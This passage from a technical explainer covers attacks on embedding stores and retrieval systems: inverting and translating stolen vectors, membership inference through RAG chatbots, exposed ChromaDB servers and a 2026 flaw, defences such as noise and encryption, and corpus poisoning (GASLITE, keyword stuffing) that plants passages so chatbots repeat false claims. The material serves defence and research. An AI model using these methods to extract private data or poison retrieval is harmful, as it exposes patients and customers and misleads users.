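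The thief also needs a lot of vectors. Translation from GTE to GTR was 81% accurate with 50,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, but only 1% with 10,000. Many small companies' databases may be too small for the attack.

Training is also slow and unreliable. A full run took one to seven days on a graphics processor. In a test with unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy. All the main parts of the method seem necessary. When Jha and colleagues left out the vector space preservation loss, the correct vector's average position fell from about 3rd to 4,197th, no better than chance. They could pick the best of several runs for their results, but a thief has no correct answers to check against and would need some other sign that a run had worked.

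### What the translated vectors revealed

In attribute inference, the thief labels the text without reconstructing it. They write a list of possible labels, embed them with their own encoder, and see which are closest to the translated vector. Jha and colleagues tried this on tweets that people had sorted into 19 topics. The closest label was correct for 24% to 38% of the tweets, depending on the encoders. The same technique got only 24% to 34% with embeddings made directly by a known encoder, so the translation lost almost nothing and most of the errors came from the labelling technique.

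Inferring diseases from the patient records was harder. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten closest matches from a list of 2,673 disease descriptions applied to the patient. The success rate was 9% to 36% for vectors translated between unrelated encoders, compared with 76% to 100% for embeddings from a known encoder. Untranslated vectors scored 3% to 20%, perhaps because most patients have several conditions and some labels fit many people. Translating from GTR to GTE raised the rate from 5% to 28%, but translating from GTR to E5 left it at 9%. A thief could not rely on translation to find out what is wrong with a particular patient.

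The team reconstructed text by feeding the translated vectors into an existing inversion method that needs no special training for each encoder. They tested it on 50 emails from Enron, the energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. The language model GPT-4o classified up to 80% of the reconstructed emails as leaking some information about the original and, in a separate test, up to 67% of reconstructed tweets.

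These percentages use a very lenient measure, the share of emails about which the thief learned anything at all. An email with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline" came back as a line about a complaint to the public involving "NROn" employees, which gives away the company and roughly what the email was about. An expense report awaiting approval came back as an "upcoming expense statement", which reveals only that somebody had expenses, but it could also count as a leak. The 80% is for the best pair of encoders, and the thief could read far fewer of the emails than that.

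### A translator that runs in ten minutes

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the neural networks with a single matrix. The result resembles the conversion matrix in ALGEN, but ALGEN needs leaked texts with their vectors to calculate it. Mini-vec2vec finds approximate pairs by itself:

1. It sorts the vectors from each encoder into 20 clusters, which tend to correspond to recurring themes.
2. It measures how similar the centre of each cluster is to the other centres in the same space, and pairs up the clusters of the two spaces so that the patterns agree.
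3. It describes every vector by its similarity to the paired centres. Each stolen vector can then be matched with the average of the 50 vectors in the other space whose descriptions are most similar.
4. It finds the rotation that best maps the stolen vectors onto their matches, and then repeats the matching and fitting to improve it.

The second step is the least obvious one. If Sᴬ(i, j) is the similarity between clusters i and j in the stolen data, and Sᴮ is the same for the thief's own data, the program looks for the pairing π that maximises

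Σᵢⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) × Sᴮ(π(i), π(j))

Suppose the stolen data has three clusters, a, b and c, with similarities of 0.7 for a and b, 0.3 for b and c, and 0.1 for a and c. The thief has three clusters of their own, which they know are about cookery, nutrition and medicine. Cookery and nutrition have a similarity of 0.7, nutrition and medicine 0.3, and cookery and medicine 0.1. Pairing a with cookery, b with nutrition and c with medicine gives a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.59, counting each pair of clusters once. Swapping nutrition and medicine gives only 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.23. The thief can therefore guess that c is about medicine without decoding any vectors. Real clusters don't match this neatly, so Dar repeats the clustering and pairing 30 times and combines the results.

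With the same five encoders, top-1 accuracy was at least 96% for every combination, and for GTR to E5 it was 98%, compared with vec2vec's 84%. The method used 60,000 texts, including 8,192 for testing, and each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The results barely changed between runs, so a thief would have less need to guess which run had worked.

Mini-vec2vec greatly reduces the compute needed for the attack, but it hasn't been shown to make the attack more powerful. Dar tested it only on Natural Questions and did not try to extract any information from the translated vectors. Both sets of texts came from the same collection, so their themes matched almost perfectly. A real thief would have to guess what the stolen texts are about and collect similar ones.

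### Was this document in the collection?

Membership inference means finding out whether a particular text is in a collection. The answer can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the text. For example, if a referral letter is in an addiction clinic's database, the person it refers is probably a patient there.

A thief who has the vectors and the right encoder can embed the letter and look for an identical vector. If the vectors have been translated, the thief will find only close matches, and the accuracy figures for vec2vec give a rough idea of how often the right one would rank first.

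An outsider without any stolen vectors may be able to use the search function instead. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) compared attack queries with every document in a collection. If the target document was there, its similarity score stood out from the rest, which roughly followed a normal distribution. For n documents whose scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, chance alone would produce a top score of around

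μ + σ√(2 ln n)

With 10,000 documents, a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08, this comes to 0.30 + 0.08 × 4.29 ≈ 0.64. A query that copies much of a stored document might score 0.9. The paper uses this gap to detect attackers, but an attacker who could see the scores could also use it to check whether the database contains a particular document.

Most search systems don't show their scores, but if the retriever feeds a chatbot, an attacker can use the chatbot's answers to infer what the retriever found. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) presents MEntA, an attack that needs only five questions per document. The attacker asks varied questions about the document's contents, splits each answer into single claims, and uses a language model to check whether the document supports them. If it supports many of them, the retriever probably fetched the document. If the chatbot refuses to answer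 or makes things up, the document is probably not in the database. *E-MIA* (2026) describes a similar attack that uses exam-style questions in four formats to test the chatbot on specific details.

The details matter because a chatbot could answer an easy question from general knowledge or from another document on the same subject. Both attacks also require a copy of the target document, so an attacker can use them to confirm that the document is in the database but not to find out what else is there.

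### Databases anyone can read

Some vector databases keep the text with the embeddings. Chroma, a popular open-source one also called ChromaDB, does this and returns the text when a query matches.

UpGuard (2025), a security company, searched the public internet for Chroma databases in April 2025 and found 1,170. It requested a list of each database's collections and then their contents. About a third of the databases (406) returned data without requiring a password. The others either blocked the requests or were empty. Chroma warned in its documentation that authentication was off by default.

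Most of the 406 databases seemed to be experiments with little unique data. Some were clearly in use, though, and the largest had 4,315 collections. Several contained harmless descriptions of flats and hotels in India, but one held the customer support chats of an e-commerce service. An intruder could also change the contents of an open database and so influence what a chatbot tells its users.

The worst leak in the survey was from My Jedai, a very small Russian company that lets customers build their own chatbots. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) describes 341 collections of plain text, including pages of mystical doctrine and advice on romantic relationships. The researchers searched for "gmail.com" and found survey responses from designers in a programme run by the design company Canva, with 571 email addresses and people's countries and complaints about the programme. These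 details would make it much easier to send the designers a convincing fake email from Canva. My Jedai secured the database a day after UpGuard reported the leak.

Later counts vary. In July 2025, Trend Micro (2025) reported more than 200 Chroma servers with no authentication. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues) counted 2,500 exposed Chroma servers between September and mid-December of that year. The July figure covers only servers without authentication, while the later one covers all Chroma servers that appeared on the internet over more than three months, so the difference doesn't show how much the number of open databases grew. *Fault Lines* also doesn't report how many of the 2,500 servers would have given data to a stranger.

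Girnus and colleagues had a language model sort a sample of the documents, and it labelled some as personal information. No human checked the labels, and the researchers advise taking them with "a large pinch of salt".

Other scans give examples but no totals. Orca Security, which sells tools for finding such databases, reports open ones containing patients' diagnoses and photographs, national ID numbers and facial recognition records. One database held support tickets in which customers had sent their passwords. The passwords still worked, and Orca's researchers used them to log in to customers' accounts on other platforms. An intruder may find such passwords easily by using the database's own similarity search to look for text about credentials. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) reports an open Qdrant database with more than a hundred pages of internal documents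 on uranium mining.

### The ChromaDB flaw of 2026

*ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) found that attackers could get into the Python version of the ChromaDB server before it checked their password, so requiring one didn't keep them out. A request to create a collection can specify an encoder for the server to download from Hugging Face, and can also permit the server to run code that comes with that encoder.

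The server did all of this before checking whether the user had logged in. An attacker could therefore upload a model with malicious code, ask the server to load it, and gain control before the server rejected the request. They could then read any file, key or password that the database program had access to.

Tonglet, who published the flaw for the security company HiddenLayer on 18 May 2026, found that 73% of the ChromaDB servers visible on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later, the versions with the vulnerable feature. The share that attackers could take over is probably much smaller, because ChromaDB also has a server written in Rust that doesn't have the flaw, and the standard start command and ready-made packages use it. Versions older than 1.0.0 don't have this flaw either. In late 2025, the most common version that Girnus and colleagues saw was 0.6.3, from January of that year.

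HiddenLayer says it first contacted Chroma in February 2026 and tried three more times before publishing. Version 1.5.8 was still vulnerable, and Hadrian, another security company, shows the same code in version 1.5.9. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* describes a related flaw that lets someone with a valid login use an older interface to get around the barriers between customers' data, so the thief could be another customer of the same service.

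### When a thief needs to decode the vectors

None of the exposures above required anyone to invert an embedding. An intruder who takes over a whole server will usually find the text there, and may also find the encoder's name in the settings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sensibly recommends recording the encoder and its version beside the vectors, because vectors from different versions can't be compared. But a thief who copies those records may not need vec2vec. If the encoder is publicly available, they can use a stronger attack such as vec2text.

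Inversion matters most when a company protects the text better than the vectors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that access controls on the text do not protect the vectors. For example, a hospital might keep its notes in a secure records system and send only embeddings and ID numbers to an outside company that runs the search. A dishonest employee of that company could not read the notes but could try to reconstruct them from the embeddings, and would probably know which encoder the hospital used.

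Deleted documents can cause the same problem. If a company erases a customer's messages but leaves the embeddings in the search index or an old backup, those vectors may be the only remaining copy of what the customer wrote.

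## Which defences protect stored embeddings?

Encryption protects stored embeddings from a thief who doesn't have the key, but most search systems must decrypt the vectors to compare them. Researchers have tried altering the vectors so that they can still be searched but a thief can't turn them back into text. Several of these methods stop the standard attacks while search works almost as well. Few researchers have tested them against an attacker who knows about the defence. In 2026, one such attack undid much of the protection provided by random noise, a common defence.

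Stored embeddings are hard to protect because search and inversion use the same information. A search for "chemotherapy side effects" finds a message about Maria's treatment because the two embeddings are close. A thief with the same encoder can embed that phrase, look for the nearest stolen vectors, and learn which messages are about chemotherapy. A defence can hide details that search doesn't need, such as the exact wording, or limit who can compare embeddings, but it can't hide a message's subject from someone who can run searches.

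### Adding random noise

Morris and colleagues proposed a simple defence when they published vec2text. The company storing the embeddings adds a random number to each coordinate and keeps only the result. The numbers come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

Suppose the original embedding has length 1 and d coordinates. The squared length of the noise is then about d × s². In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to any given vector, so by Pythagoras the noisy vector has a length of about √(1 + ds²). Its cosine similarity with the original is therefore

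cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + ds²)

For 768 dimensions and s = 0.01, ds² is 0.0768 and the cosine is about 0.96. For s = 0.1, ds² is 7.68 and the cosine drops to about 0.34.

Search still works well with the smaller amount of noise because it measures each document only along the query's direction, where the noise is about s. If two documents score 0.80 and 0.70, noise of 0.01 almost never reverses their order, but noise of 0.1 does so about 24% of the time. If the scores are only 0.01 apart, noise of 0.01 also reverses the order about 24% of the time.

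Inversion is more sensitive to noise because it uses all 768 coordinates. Noise of 0.01 in each coordinate moves the whole vector by √768 × 0.01 ≈ 0.28, which lowers its cosine with the original to about 0.96. In the Nabo Gass example, a guess with the wrong birthday and town had a cosine of 0.99 with the original, so this much noise can easily hide such details.

In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on scientific abstracts cut to 32 tokens. The table gives search quality as nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the reconstruction and the original share. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the cosines come from the formula above.

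| Noise (s) | Expected cosine | Search quality | BLEU of reconstruction | ROUGE-1 of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 24.3 | 80.2 | 93.5 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 24.2 | 55.0 | 84.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 23.0 | 5.1 | 36.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.87 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 22.0 |

At s = 0.01, search quality fell by about 5%, while the reconstructions lost nearly all of the original phrasing. Seputis and Langerak found the same pattern on five collections, including the same set of scientific abstracts, and also concluded that 0.01 was the best setting.

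They also tried rounding, which many companies already use to save storage. Storing each coordinate in 8 bits instead of 32 cut the attack's BLEU score from 59.1 to 19.0 on a collection of arguments without any loss of search quality, but only from 35.9 to 27.3 on Quora questions. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues found much less benefit. Their attack kept 93% of its ROUGE-L score with 8-bit rounding and 59% with a single bit per coordinate. Their reconstructions were poor even without rounding, so there was less fine detail for rounding to destroy. Both teams trained their attack models on unrounded vectors, and an attacker could presumably do better by training on rounded ones.

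### An attacker who removes the noise

The noise tests had the same weakness. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained their attack only on clean embeddings. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (August 2026), Wang, Cui and colleagues tested an attacker who prepares for the noise, using their method, DAEI.

The attacker can submit texts to the company's embedding service but never sees a clean vector, because the service adds noise to everything it returns. They know the noise is Gaussian, and they can estimate s to within about 1% by submitting the same text ten times and measuring how much the results vary.

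Vec2text does badly here because it compares the stolen vector with the embedding of its latest guess, and both are noisy. The two errors are independent, so the difference between the vectors contains noise with a length of about √2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39. As the guesses improve, the real difference shrinks but the noise doesn't, so the corrections increasingly respond to random errors. Wang and colleagues call this the "Double Noise Trap".

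DAEI cleans both vectors before comparing them, using a small neural network, h, that estimates the clean vector from the noisy one, y. Training such a network normally requires clean examples. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2s² × div h(y) − ds²

The first term is the squared distance the network moves the vector. The divergence, div h(y), measures how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in its input. On average, the whole expression equals the squared distance between the network's output and the clean vector, even though the clean vector does not appear in it. For example, a network that changes nothing has a first term of 0 and a divergence of d, so the estimate is 2ds² − ds² = ds², the average squared length of the noise left in the vector.

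The first version of the network removed only 24% to 29% of the squared error, but this greatly improved the attack. For GTR embeddings with noise of 0.01, DAEI reached a BLEU score of 48.8 on texts of up to 32 tokens. Vec2text scored 19.2 when trained on the noisy vectors and 62.5 when there was no noise. For the GTE encoder, the corresponding scores were 31.5, 12.5 and 43.9. The method from *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), which has some resistance to noise, scored only about 1 in this test.

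More noise doesn't help much. When Wang and colleagues doubled the noise to 0.02 without retraining the attack, DAEI still scored 39.7. Feng and colleagues had found that this much noise reduces search quality by about 15%. The attack also worked on unfamiliar medical exam questions, with a BLEU score of 48.7. It scored only 7.9 on news articles, but vec2text scored only 10.2 on them even without noise.

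The attacker needs a lot of training data, up to 7 million texts in this experiment. But Wang and colleagues made the attack harder than it has to be in one respect. Anyone can download GTR and GTE, so a real attacker who recognised the encoder could produce clean vectors for training and embed each guess without noise. Gaussian noise of 0.01 makes inversion harder but doesn't anonymise the vectors.

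### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn from a published result. For a single embedding, the relevant version is local differential privacy, in which the owner adds the noise before the vector goes to anyone else. A random procedure M satisfies it if, for any two texts x and x′ and any set O of possible outputs,

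Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

The "privacy budget", ε, sets the strength of the guarantee. Suppose an attacker thinks a vector is equally likely to come from either of two messages. With ε = 1, seeing the vector can shift the odds to at most 2.7 to 1. With ε = 10, the limit is 22,026 to 1, which guarantees almost nothing. The limit applies to every attack, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by people who know exactly how the noise works, but it covers only one noisy copy. If a company publishes 100 copies of the same vector with fresh noise each time, an attacker can average them and reduce the noise tenfold.

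Differential privacy makes search much less accurate because its guarantee covers any two texts. If the vector of a recipe can't be distinguished from that of a medical record, a search can't separate them either. When Chakraborttii and colleagues tried ε = 10 with a slightly relaxed form of the guarantee, the required noise was s = 0.484, and recall among the top ten search results fell to 0.4%. Reconstructions still had a ROUGE-L score of about 7, so they argue that differential privacy also fails to stop the leak completely. But that score probably reflects the words that any two English passages share, because it was the same when the noise had removed any similarity to the original vector.

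*Metric* differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee. It replaces ε in the formula with ε × D, where D is the distance between the two original embeddings. With ε = 10, two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, and the odds can shift by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4. For texts with a similarity of 0.2, the limit is about 300,000. An attacker may therefore learn what a message is about but will struggle to tell "Tuesday" from "Thursday". This suits search much better, but it may hide whether a medical test was positive or negative without hiding the name of the disease.

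### Noise aimed at sensitive words

In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) try to get more protection from the same amount of noise. The owner first lists the words to protect, such as names or diseases. A program copies sentences that contain these words, removes the words from the copies, and learns which embedding coordinates differ most between the two sets. It then adds more noise to those coordinates and less to the rest.

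The table shows the results against vec2text on FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers. The ordinary method spreads its noise evenly in all directions. Both methods satisfy a form of metric differential privacy.

| ε | Sensitive words recovered, even noise | Sensitive words recovered, targeted noise | Search quality, even noise | Search quality, targeted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
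| No noise | 77.4% | 77.4% | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| 40 | 68.9% | 68.1% | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| 20 | 55.7% | 53.4% | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| 10 | 35.2% | 31.6% | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 12.6% | 8.5% | 10.6 | 14.9 |

Targeting the noise improves both protection and search, but the two still conflict. A company that keeps nearly all of its search quality would still leak more than half of the sensitive words. The benefit was larger for some kinds of information. In hospital notes at ε = 10, the attack recovered the patient's sex in 28% of cases with targeted noise, 43% with evenly spread noise and 88% with no noise. For diseases, the rates were 18%, 23% and 70%.

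The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because its distance measure gives little weight to the protected coordinates and a lot to the others. For a coordinate that the program classifies as harmless, the exponent in the formula can be up to 1,000 times larger than if the noise were spread evenly. If the program misses a sensitive coordinate, the guarantee offers practically no protection there. Tsai and colleagues warn that people whose sensitive attributes aren't on the list may get less protection.

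They tested three existing attacks, none of them designed to get around this defence. The simplest attack only predicts which words occur in the text, and it did best against the noise. At ε = 10 on a set of sentence pairs, it found 30% of the sensitive words, while vec2text found 19%. A low vec2text score therefore doesn't mean the words are gone from the vector.

### A network trained to hide the text

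Liu, Yao and colleagues, in *Eguard*, replace the random noise with a neural network of 24 layers. It converts each embedding into a protected one, and the company stores only the latter. During training, the network has to reduce the mutual information between the text x and the protected vector ê:

I(x, ê) = H(x) − H(x | ê)

H(x) is the uncertainty about the text before seeing the vector, and H(x | ê) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the two are equal, the vector reveals nothing about the text. Nobody can calculate this exactly for real text, so a second network estimates it. The training also rewards good performance on a task such as search and keeps the vectors for opposites such as "hot" and "cold" apart.

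The attacker has stolen the protected vectors and has a collection of similar texts to train on. The defence cut the attacker's token F1 from between 83 and 99 to around 4 or 5, including for three OpenAI encoders. For one encoder, accuracy at finding matching questions fell only from 96.9% to 96.7% with the defence, but to about 50% with two methods based on differential privacy. Training took 1.6 to 3.4 times as long as without the defence. A network trained for one encoder worked less well with another, so a company that changes its encoder will probably have to train a new network.

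These results may overstate how well Eguard protects text. The protected vectors still match questions with 96.7% accuracy, so they must contain a lot of information about what the questions say. An F1 of 4 is also very low for fluent English, since even unrelated sentences share words like "the" and "of". The attacking model may have failed to adapt to the new vectors. Liu and colleagues describe Eguard as robust to adaptive attacks, but their evidence in the conference paper is that three other language models did no better as attackers. A stronger test would let the attacker submit millions of texts to the protected service and train on the vectors it returns, as DAEI does with noise.

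### Secret transformations

Another approach is to change all the vectors in a way that only the owner can reverse. *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems* (Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying every embedding by a secret number. The search results stay in the same order, but the vectors no longer have the length that an inversion model was trained on.

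The thief can undo the scaling without knowing the secret number. If the original vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the secret number is 5, the database contains (4, 3). This vector has length 5, and dividing it by its length gives (0.8, 0.6) again. The same works for any positive number, because k·e / ‖k·e‖ = e / ‖e‖. Many programs routinely normalise vectors this way, so Feng and colleagues don't consider secret scaling a defence.

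A secret rotation is harder to undo. The owner multiplies all document and query embeddings by the same orthogonal matrix T, which preserves angles and lengths, so the search results are identical. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that this reduced vec2text's ROUGE-L from 20.7 to 7.3. When they gave the attacker T, which a server must store to transform new queries, the score rose to 21.5.

An attacker may not need the key. Someone who knows the encoder and has 768 suitable texts with their rotated vectors can calculate T by solving linear equations, much as ALGEN calculates its conversion matrix. Dar's mini-vec2vec searches for a rotation between two sets of vectors without any matching texts. Nobody seems to have tried it on a secret rotation, but it was built to solve a very similar problem.

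### Storing questions instead of documents

Feng and colleagues' own defence, SHAQ, keeps the documents' embeddings out of the database. A language model reads each document and writes ten "shadow queries", which are questions or phrases that someone might use to find it. The company stores the embeddings of these queries in random order and keeps a separate list of which document each one belongs to. A search finds the nearest shadow query and returns its document. SHAQ protects the stored documents but does not hide what users search for.

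In the main test, the attacker can read the stored vectors and query the encoder but doesn't know about the defence. Across ten collections, vec2text's reconstructions had an average ROUGE-1 of 27, and the change in search quality ranged from −7.5 to +3.8 points. The company has to store ten vectors per document instead of one and run a large language model over the whole collection. Feng and colleagues used a model with 32 billion parameters.

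They also tested an attacker who knows how SHAQ works. This attacker picks a vector, assumes that the nine closest to it come from the same document, reconstructs all ten queries, and asks a language model to piece the document together. The average ROUGE-1 rose to 34, with a maximum of 45, still far below the scores of 69 to 98 without a defence. A thief who also steals the list of documents could mount a stronger attack, because they wouldn't have to guess which queries belong together.

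Word overlap may also understate what such a thief learns. For the message about Maria, one shadow query might be "When does Maria start chemotherapy?", which shares few words with the original but reveals the diagnosis. It is also a short, complete question, the kind of text that vec2text recovers best. The company could tell the language model to leave out names, but then nobody could find the message by searching for Maria.

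### Searching encrypted vectors

A standard cipher such as AES turns a vector into what looks like random data. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that when a language model tried to decode such data, it produced grammatical sentences unrelated to the original, and that random numbers gave much the same result. The protection holds even if the attacker knows how AES works, as long as the key stays secret. But an ordinary server decrypts the vectors to search them, so an attacker who controls the running server can read them.

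Homomorphic encryption removes this weakness by letting a server add and multiply encrypted numbers, which is enough to compute a dot product. Choosing the ten best results is much harder, because the server has to build every comparison out of long chains of additions and multiplications. According to *GoldenRetriever* (2026), this can take more than 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) per query, even for a modest collection.

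*GoldenRetriever* selects every document that scores above a threshold, instead of ranking them. It does this with a polynomial that is close to 1 for scores above the threshold and close to 0 for the rest. The paper reports a much shorter wait and search quality comparable to that of an unencrypted system. In other designs, the user's computer and the server exchange messages during a search. This adds delay and complexity, and the messages can reveal intermediate scores or which entries the search touched. *PRAG* (2026) adds that a practical system must update encrypted documents in real time.

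*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) proposes a compromise called CAPRISE. The server can compare an encrypted query with the encrypted documents, but it can't compare the documents with one another. This is meant to stop vec2text and attacks that look for patterns among the stored vectors, such as matching clusters. CAPRISE still reveals to the server which documents are closest to each query, so a dishonest employee who could get a query like "chemotherapy" encrypted could pick out the cancer patients without decrypting anything.

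### Passwords, separate stores and deletion

Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings the same way as the original text. For most companies, this will protect embeddings better than any of the methods above. The 406 open databases that UpGuard found had no password, and adding noise to the vectors would not have helped where the text was stored next to them. The ChromaDB flaw of 2026 shows that a password isn't always enough, so the database also shouldn't be reachable from the public internet. Elaasar and Lopes point out that vectors also sit in memory caches and travel between a company's internal services, and those copies need the same protection.

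Access rules can also limit what a legitimate user finds. For example, an employee who searches for "redundancies" shouldn't get a confidential draft from the personnel department. Altering the vectors can't prevent this, because search still has to work for that employee, so the system has to check each user's permissions before it returns a document. Limiting the number of queries also helps against attackers who need thousands of them.

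Giving each customer a separate store with its own key limits the damage from a stolen password to one customer. In a shared store, the software has to filter out other customers' documents on every search, and one mistake in the filter can expose them all. Neither arrangement protects customers from the company that runs the servers if it also holds the keys. A hospital that doesn't trust its search provider needs encryption with a key that the provider doesn't hold.

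Deleting a document should also remove its vector, but the delete command often leaves the vector in place. Many databases link their vectors into a network that searches follow, and removing an entry would break the links, so they only mark it as deleted. Chakraborttii and colleagues put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into ChromaDB and deleted 500. The database no longer returned them, but all 500 vectors were still in its files. From the deleted vectors of 98 biographies, vec2text recovered 25.5% of the names of people. The tool recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the team retrained it on medical text.

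Their remedy is to encrypt the deleted vectors and destroy the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors. The key must be permanently erased, and they found that an ordinary delete command in the SQLite database can leave it recoverable. The company must also delete any backups made before the deletion.

None of the methods for hiding text stops someone from changing a stored vector. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) considers an attacker who leaves a document's text and digital signature intact but moves its vector closer to a popular query. An auditor can embed the text again and compare the result with the stored vector. The same encoder gives slightly different numbers on different hardware, so the auditor might accept any cosine similarity above 0.99. That lets the attacker rotate the vector by up to 8 degrees, which is often more than the top result's lead. With a tolerance based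 on the difference between an 8-bit and a 32-bit version of the encoder, 98% to 100% of queries were open to manipulation. In an attack on a compressed index, every altered vector passed the check, and the attacker's document came first for 25% of the targeted queries. Comparing the compressed codes exactly, with a small allowance for measured rounding errors, blocked all of these attacks.

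## How does a planted document reach the top of the results, and what stops it?

Anyone who can add text to a searchable collection can attempt corpus poisoning, which means planting a passage so that it ranks above legitimate documents. Researchers added only ten passages to a collection of more than eight million and got planted passages into the top ten results for most searches on a topic. Doing this for all searches at once is much harder. Many published attacks fail when the system also splits documents into chunks and reranks the results, but an attacker who plans for these steps can get past them. No known defence at the retrieval stage reliably stops a well-written document that simply says something false.

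### A place in the list

The attacker wants the planted document to rank high in the results. The attack works once a person or program gets that document instead of the right one, even if no chatbot is involved. For example, someone who looks up their bank's phone number and finds a fraudster's number at the top may well call it. Many researchers therefore report how often at least one planted passage appears in the top ten or twenty results. Others count only the cases where a chatbot repeats the false claim, which also depends on the chatbot.

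For n target queries q₁ to qₙ and an encoder E, the attacker looks for a passage p with the highest possible average score:

(1/n) Σᵢ E(qᵢ) · E(p)

This equals the dot product of E(p) with the average of the query embeddings. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) uses this equality to simplify the problem. The attacker needs only one target, that average, and doesn't have to see any other documents in the collection.

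The earlier two-dimensional example had a query at (0.8, 0.6) and documents at (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96). If another user's query is at (0.6, 0.8), each document scores 0.936 on the query closer to it and 0.80 on the other. The average of the two queries is (0.7, 0.7), or (0.707, 0.707) after scaling to length 1. A planted passage at that point scores 0.8 × 0.707 + 0.6 × 0.707 = 0.99 on both queries, so it ranks first for both users even if it answers neither question.

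This gets harder as the queries become more varied. If all the embeddings have length 1 and the average similarity between two different queries is c, the best average score that any passage can reach is

√(c + (1 − c)/n)

The two queries above have a similarity of 0.96, which gives a limit of √0.98 ≈ 0.99. For 100 queries on one topic with an average similarity of 0.7, the limit is about 0.84, and for 100 unrelated queries with an average similarity of 0.1, it is about 0.33. If honest documents typically score 0.8, a single planted passage could compete with them across the 100 queries on one topic, but not across the 100 unrelated ones.

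An attacker who wants to cover more varied queries can sort them into groups of similar ones and write a passage for each group.

### From a target vector to a piece of text

The attacker can calculate the target vector easily but can add only text to the collection, so they have to find words that the encoder will turn into a vector close to the target. This resembles embedding inversion but is easier in one respect, because any text that produces such a vector will work, even nonsense.

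Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small number of such passages could rise in the results for many different queries. They used a method called HotFlip, which many later researchers adopted. GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, works on the same principle but searches more effectively. The passage begins with the message the attacker wants people to read, and a program chooses the words after it. The program uses the encoder's gradients to estimate how changing each word would affect the score. It tests promising replacements, keeps the ones that bring the passage closer to the target, and repeats.

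In one example, the message was "Voldemort was right all along!" and the words that followed included "wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy". A person would notice something wrong with this passage, but the encoder does not separately test whether a text makes sense.

Researchers call this a white-box attack because it uses the model's internals. Ben-Tov and Sharif name the search engine Meilisearch and the chatbot interface Open WebUI as products that use freely downloadable encoders.

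They also found a practical flaw in the older attack. It optimised a list of tokens, but an attacker can submit only ordinary text. The encoder may split that text into a different list of tokens, and the passage then loses much of its score. GASLITE discards any wording that would be split differently.

### One query, one topic or everything

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine encoders on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. The table shows how well the attack worked against three targets, from narrowest to broadest.

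| Target | Planted passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One query, known in advance | 1 | First place every time, on all nine encoders |
| Unseen queries on one topic | 10 | In the top ten for more than half of the queries, on six of the nine encoders |
| Unseen queries on any subject | 100 | In the top ten for 5% to 20% of the queries, on most encoders |

An attacker targeting a single query may not need any optimisation. The malicious message alone never reached the top ten results, but with the text of the query added, it did so 31% to 96% of the time, depending on the encoder. This is keyword stuffing, a trick website owners have long used, and it requires no knowledge of the encoder.

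The topic test is closer to what a real attacker would want, since someone spreading lies about a politician can't know exactly what people will type. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics, prepared the passages with half the queries on each, and tested them on the other half. Keyword stuffing mostly failed. With ten optimised passages, about one in 880,000 of the collection, at least one reached the top 100 for nearly every query on every encoder. A place in the top 100 matters if a reranker then picks its results from a long shortlist.

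The researchers also calculated how well a perfect attack would do by placing vectors exactly at the centres of the query groups, without finding text to match. GASLITE achieved most of that success on every encoder, so a better search for words probably wouldn't add much. The differences between encoders therefore probably come from how they arrange their embeddings.

For the attack on all queries at once, the program had 25,000 sample queries, and the test used about 7,000 others. A single planted passage never reached the top ten. A hundred passages occasionally did, while the older attack stayed below 6%. The attacker could add more passages, but a thousand odd-looking documents would be easier to spot than ten. Some of the passages also rose in the results for other sets of queries, especially sets on a narrow subject such as finance or science.

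A later test suggests that the topic attack also works on a commercial encoder. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) planted ten passages in a collection of about eight million and tried 62 unseen queries about Harry Potter. At least one passage reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of the queries on both the open encoder E5 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. With so few queries, these figures could easily be off by 10 percentage points, and a topic with less distinctive vocabulary might give different results.

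### Why some encoders are easier to fool

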